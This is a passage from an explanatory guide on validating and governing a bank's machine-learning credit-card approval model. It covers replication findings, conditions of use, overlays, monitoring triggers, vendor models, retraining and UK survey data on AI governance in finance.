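The bank first adds the model to its inventory, the list of all its models. In 2011 the agencies suggested including details such as a model's purpose, inputs, restrictions, responsible staff and validation dates. In 2026 the agencies called an inventory common industry practice and left most of the content to the bank. The entry for this model limits its purpose to approving or refusing standard card applications and names the head of card lending as owner. Because the model is complex and material, the bank's policy puts it in the top risk tier, which requires full replication and a committee decision.

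The validator replicates the model in three steps, working backwards from the finished product.

1. She loads the saved model and scores the test loans again. The PDs match the developers' figures, so she has the right file.
2. She retrains the model from the stored data, and 1.8% of the decisions change. The developers had recorded the seed but not the number of threads. With the original 16 threads, the trees match.
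3. She extracts the data again from the bank's source systems and gets 404,000 accounts instead of 400,000. The bank had sold the other 4,000 to debt collectors, and each sale had deleted the account from the table that the developers used.

All 4,000 accounts had defaulted, so the true default rate in the data is 5.0%, not 4.0%. The training and test samples both lacked accounts of this kind, so every test in the developers' file had looked fine. Neither a SHAP chart nor a comparison with a challenger model trained on the same table would have revealed the gap.

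She then runs the direct checks described in earlier sections and sends the developers her findings.

| Finding | Developers' reply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The data lack 4,000 defaulted accounts | They agree | They restore the accounts and retrain |
| New customers' PD jumps from 6% to 20% for balances near $1,200 | They object that the pattern improves the AUC on held-out loans, then give way when she shows that the phone promotion behind it has ended | They remove the promotion's accounts and retrain |
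| Predicted risk falls as the number of other credit cards rises from none to two | They show the same fall in each of five years, with over 10,000 borrowers a year | She withdraws the finding |
| The data contain nobody who spends over 60% of income on debt | They agree but have no such data | Condition of use |
| The data contain no recession | They agree but have no such data | Condition of use |

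The retrained model is a different model, so she repeats her tests on it. Its AUC is 0.781. She recommends approval with conditions, and the committee agrees.

### The conditions

The committee uses all the usual remedies for a model's limitations that the Federal Reserve listed in its 2011 cover letter: adjusting the model's output, restricting its use, relying partly on other models, and applying other compensating controls.

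The conditions of use restrict the model to the standard card. In the first year, the model may accept at most 10,000 applicants whom the scorecard would have refused. Applicants who spend more than 55% of their income on debt go to an underwriter.

The committee also imposes an overlay, an adjustment to the model's output. The bank will add 0.2 to every applicant's log-odds until it has a full year of outcomes. This raises a PD of 5.0% to 6.0%, and with a cut-off of 8% the bank now refuses anyone whose unadjusted PD is above about 6.6%. In 2011 the agencies accepted this kind of conservatism but warned that a bank should justify it and should not use it as an excuse for leaving a model unimproved. The committee records its reason, that the data include no recession, and an end date. The overlay covers only about a one-fifth rise in defaults, and a recession could cause a much larger one,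 so the committee also sets triggers for action.

| Trigger | Action |
|---|---|
| Over 2.5% of new accounts miss a payment in their first three months | The bank halves the cap of 10,000, and the validator investigates |
| The share of applicants in the highest-risk band rises by a quarter | The validator reviews the model within 30 days |
| Underwriters reverse over 10% of the model's decisions that they review | The developers study the reversed cases |
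| A credit bureau field is missing for over 5% of a day's applicants | The system switches to the scorecard |

Staff can switch to the old scorecard only if they keep monitoring it and run it every day on the same applicants as the new model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite similar advice from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, which wants an AI system to fail safely or pass cases to a person when unexpected conditions make it unreliable.

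### Using a model before validation is complete

Suppose the credit bureau gives three weeks' notice that it will stop supplying a field the scorecard needs, but the validator needs ten weeks to check the replacement model. The 2026 guidance allows a bank with such an urgent business need to use the model before validation is finished, provided it tells the relevant people about the model's limitations and chooses suitable controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring. This bank might let the new model decide a tenth of the applications, with credit limits of at most $1,000, and send the rest to underwriters.

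The 2011 guidance also allowed temporary exceptions, but the agencies wanted controls on them, such as timelines for completing the validation. The 2026 guidance includes no deadline, so a provisional model could stay in use for years. A bank can prevent this by giving the provisional approval an expiry date, after which the system stops using the model unless the committee has signed it off. The 2026 guidance also doesn't define "urgent". Losing a data field is a good reason for provisional use because the bank can't postpone the loss, whereas a marketing campaign can usually wait ten weeks.

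### An examiner's questions a year later

Fourteen months after approval, an examiner picks the card model as a sample of the bank's work and asks what the validator found and what the bank changed. The missing 4,000 accounts are a good answer because they show that the bank acted on criticism.

She then compares the conditions with the records. The model accepted 9,400 applicants the scorecard would have refused, which is within the cap. But in month seven, 2.7% of new accounts missed an early payment, and the card managers waited nine weeks before halving the cap. She wants to know who allowed the delay. She also finds that the student-card team began using the scores in month ten, although the committee had approved the model only for the standard card.

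The bank broke its own rules twice, even if the model ranked borrowers well throughout. Without evidence of financial harm, these lapses would probably lead only to an informal observation from an OCC or FDIC examiner. The written conditions would still help the bank's validators and auditors, who can object to a breach of bank policy without proving harm.

### When a vendor withholds the code or the data

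RiskSpan, a consultancy that validates models for clients, says that validators of vendor models often lack the code, the development data, adequate documentation, access to the developer, and a clear view of what the custom settings do. They may therefore be unable to carry out the last two replication steps, and without the model file they can't carry out the first.

In 2011 the agencies expected banks to obtain evidence from the vendor about a product's design, testing and limitations, to keep as much knowledge in-house as possible, and to plan for the possibility that the vendor would no longer be available. In 2026 the agencies acknowledge that a bank may not receive the code, data or methodology. They still recommend that the bank understand the development data, but they don't explain how it can do so in that case.

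Before signing the contract, a bank can negotiate for the right to submit test applicants, and also for a description of the borrowers in the training data, a version number with every score, notice before each retraining, and several months in which the old version stays available. It can also check for unannounced changes by submitting the same 10,000 stored applicants every month. If the bank supplies all the inputs, any change in the applicants' PDs means that the vendor has altered the model. If the vendor fetches credit records itself, the PDs will also change whenever the records do.

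A bank that submitted test applicants to a vendor's model would find the phone promotion, but not that 4,000 defaulters were missing from the training data. It would learn about the missing defaulters only when its own customers defaulted, a year or more later. It is therefore reasonable to give a vendor's model a lower cap and approval for a shorter period, even if it has a better AUC.

UK financial firms report knowing much less about the AI systems they buy than about those they build. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports results from the Bank of England and FCA survey *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published in October. In the survey, 77% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of their internally developed AI systems, but only 24% claimed it for third-party ones. About 81% relied on vendors' assurances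 and contracts instead, and 54% reported difficulty applying model risk management to vendors' models. These figures cover all kinds of AI, so the gap for credit models alone could be smaller or larger.

### When retraining makes a new model

Refitting a scorecard on another year of loans changes perhaps 15 weights, and the developer can print the old and new ones side by side. Retraining a boosted-tree model with 500 trees replaces all of them. If a bank decided whether a model was new by how many of its parts had changed, every retraining would produce a new model, and quarterly retraining would require 40 weeks of validation a year at ten weeks each.

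In 2011 the agencies called for validation of all redevelopment, and of material changes in structure or technique, before use. Smaller adjustments needed independent review. The agencies didn't define "material", and in 2026 they said only that the timing and nature of validation depend partly on how often and how much a model changes. A bank can decide whether a change is material by looking at what the developers altered and how the model's decisions changed.

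| Change | Example | Reasonable review |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | Multiply everyone's odds of default by 1.1, which leaves the ranking unchanged | Compare the new PDs with actual defaults |
| Retraining by the same recipe | Add the latest year's loans, with the same variables, settings and constraints | Score the same applicants with both versions, and repeat the direct checks |
| Redevelopment | Add data on current accounts, allow deeper trees, or redefine default | Validate the model in full |

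Suppose the bank retrains its card model using the same procedure, and 3.0% of decisions change among 100,000 recent applicants. If retraining on the old data with a new random seed changes 2.4% of decisions, most of the 3.0% is probably due to chance. The validator should also check which 3,000 applicants were affected. If they are scattered around the cut-off, the change is probably harmless, but if 800 of them applied through the same shop, the new trees may have learned the effects of another promotion.

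The validator should compare each retrained version with the last one the committee approved, as well as with its immediate predecessor. Four quarterly retrainings that each change 3% of decisions could together change the decisions for up to 12% of applicants. The conditions of use should also carry over, because retraining adds no data on recessions unless the new loans cover one.

### What banks report doing

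The previous edition of the UK survey, the Bank of England and FCA's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), has the most useful public detail on the methods in this field. Gradient boosting accounted for 32% of the AI uses that the 118 firms reported, far more than any other type of model. Of the firms using AI, 81% used an explanation method, most often feature importance (72%) or Shapley values (64%), and over half used at least three methods.

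Yet 46% of the firms using or planning to use AI reported only a partial understanding of it, compared with 34% that claimed complete understanding. A firm can therefore use explanation software and still say it only partly understands its systems. The regulators attribute the partial understanding largely to third-party models, so the figures don't show that banks misunderstand boosted trees they built themselves.

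Of the firms that completed the full 2026 survey, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards. Only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported periodic reviews, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The regulators caution against direct comparisons with earlier years because the survey's respondents and scope have changed. Generative AI now makes up 56% of the reported systems, so the weak monitoring may mostly concern chatbots and coding tools.

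A commercial survey of 300 banking executives in 31 countries, conducted by the research firm FT Longitude, suggests a similar gap. In it, 18% said their banks had fully operational, embedded governance for AI models, while 63% would consider less transparent AI for better performance. EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026) notes that SAS and Microsoft, which sell AI software, sponsored the research. The trade publication Risk.net also runs a benchmarking series on the subject, *Model Risk Benchmarking 2026*.

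Public findings about particular credit models are rare, partly because US examiners' findings about individual banks are confidential. In one public case, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement in July 2025 with Earnest, a student-loan company that is not a bank, over claims that included a failure to test its AI underwriting models for unfair effects on some groups of applicants. Supervisors more often publish general lessons without naming firms. For example, *AI in financial services* (2026), from the UK's FCA, describes good and poor practice, drawing partly on the regulator's supervisory work.

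### Does documentation become paperwork?

Many bankers regard model files as a ritual in which developers copy last year's text, validators check that every heading has something under it, and nobody reads the result. The survey partly supports this complaint, since nearly all firms have policies but only about half report monitoring. The files also take considerable time to write. The median large UK bank reported 39 uses of AI in 2024, and if each file took six weeks, one developer would need about five years to write them all.

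The agencies that issued the 2011 guidance noted that people who know a model well may not appreciate the value of documenting it, and recommended that banks give them incentives to do it properly. Those that issued the 2026 guidance responded by asking for less documentation. The consultancy Protiviti, in *The Model Has Changed*, expects banks with effective risk-based frameworks to be better able to concentrate on their most material risks. Lighter documentation makes sense for a model that chooses who gets a leaflet, where an inventory entry and a page of notes will do.

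When the files for a card-approval model go unread, the better response is to put them to use. The validator found the missing 4,000 defaulters because the developers had recorded which tables they used and how many accounts they extracted, which takes two lines. A bank can test any file by asking an analyst who has never seen the model to rebuild it from the file and list the applicants whose PDs should be trusted least. If the analyst fails, the bank learns which pages are missing, and it can cut the pages the analyst never needed. Training software can record seeds, settings, versions and account counts automatically, so the developers have to write only the reasons and the known limits, which the committee needs most.
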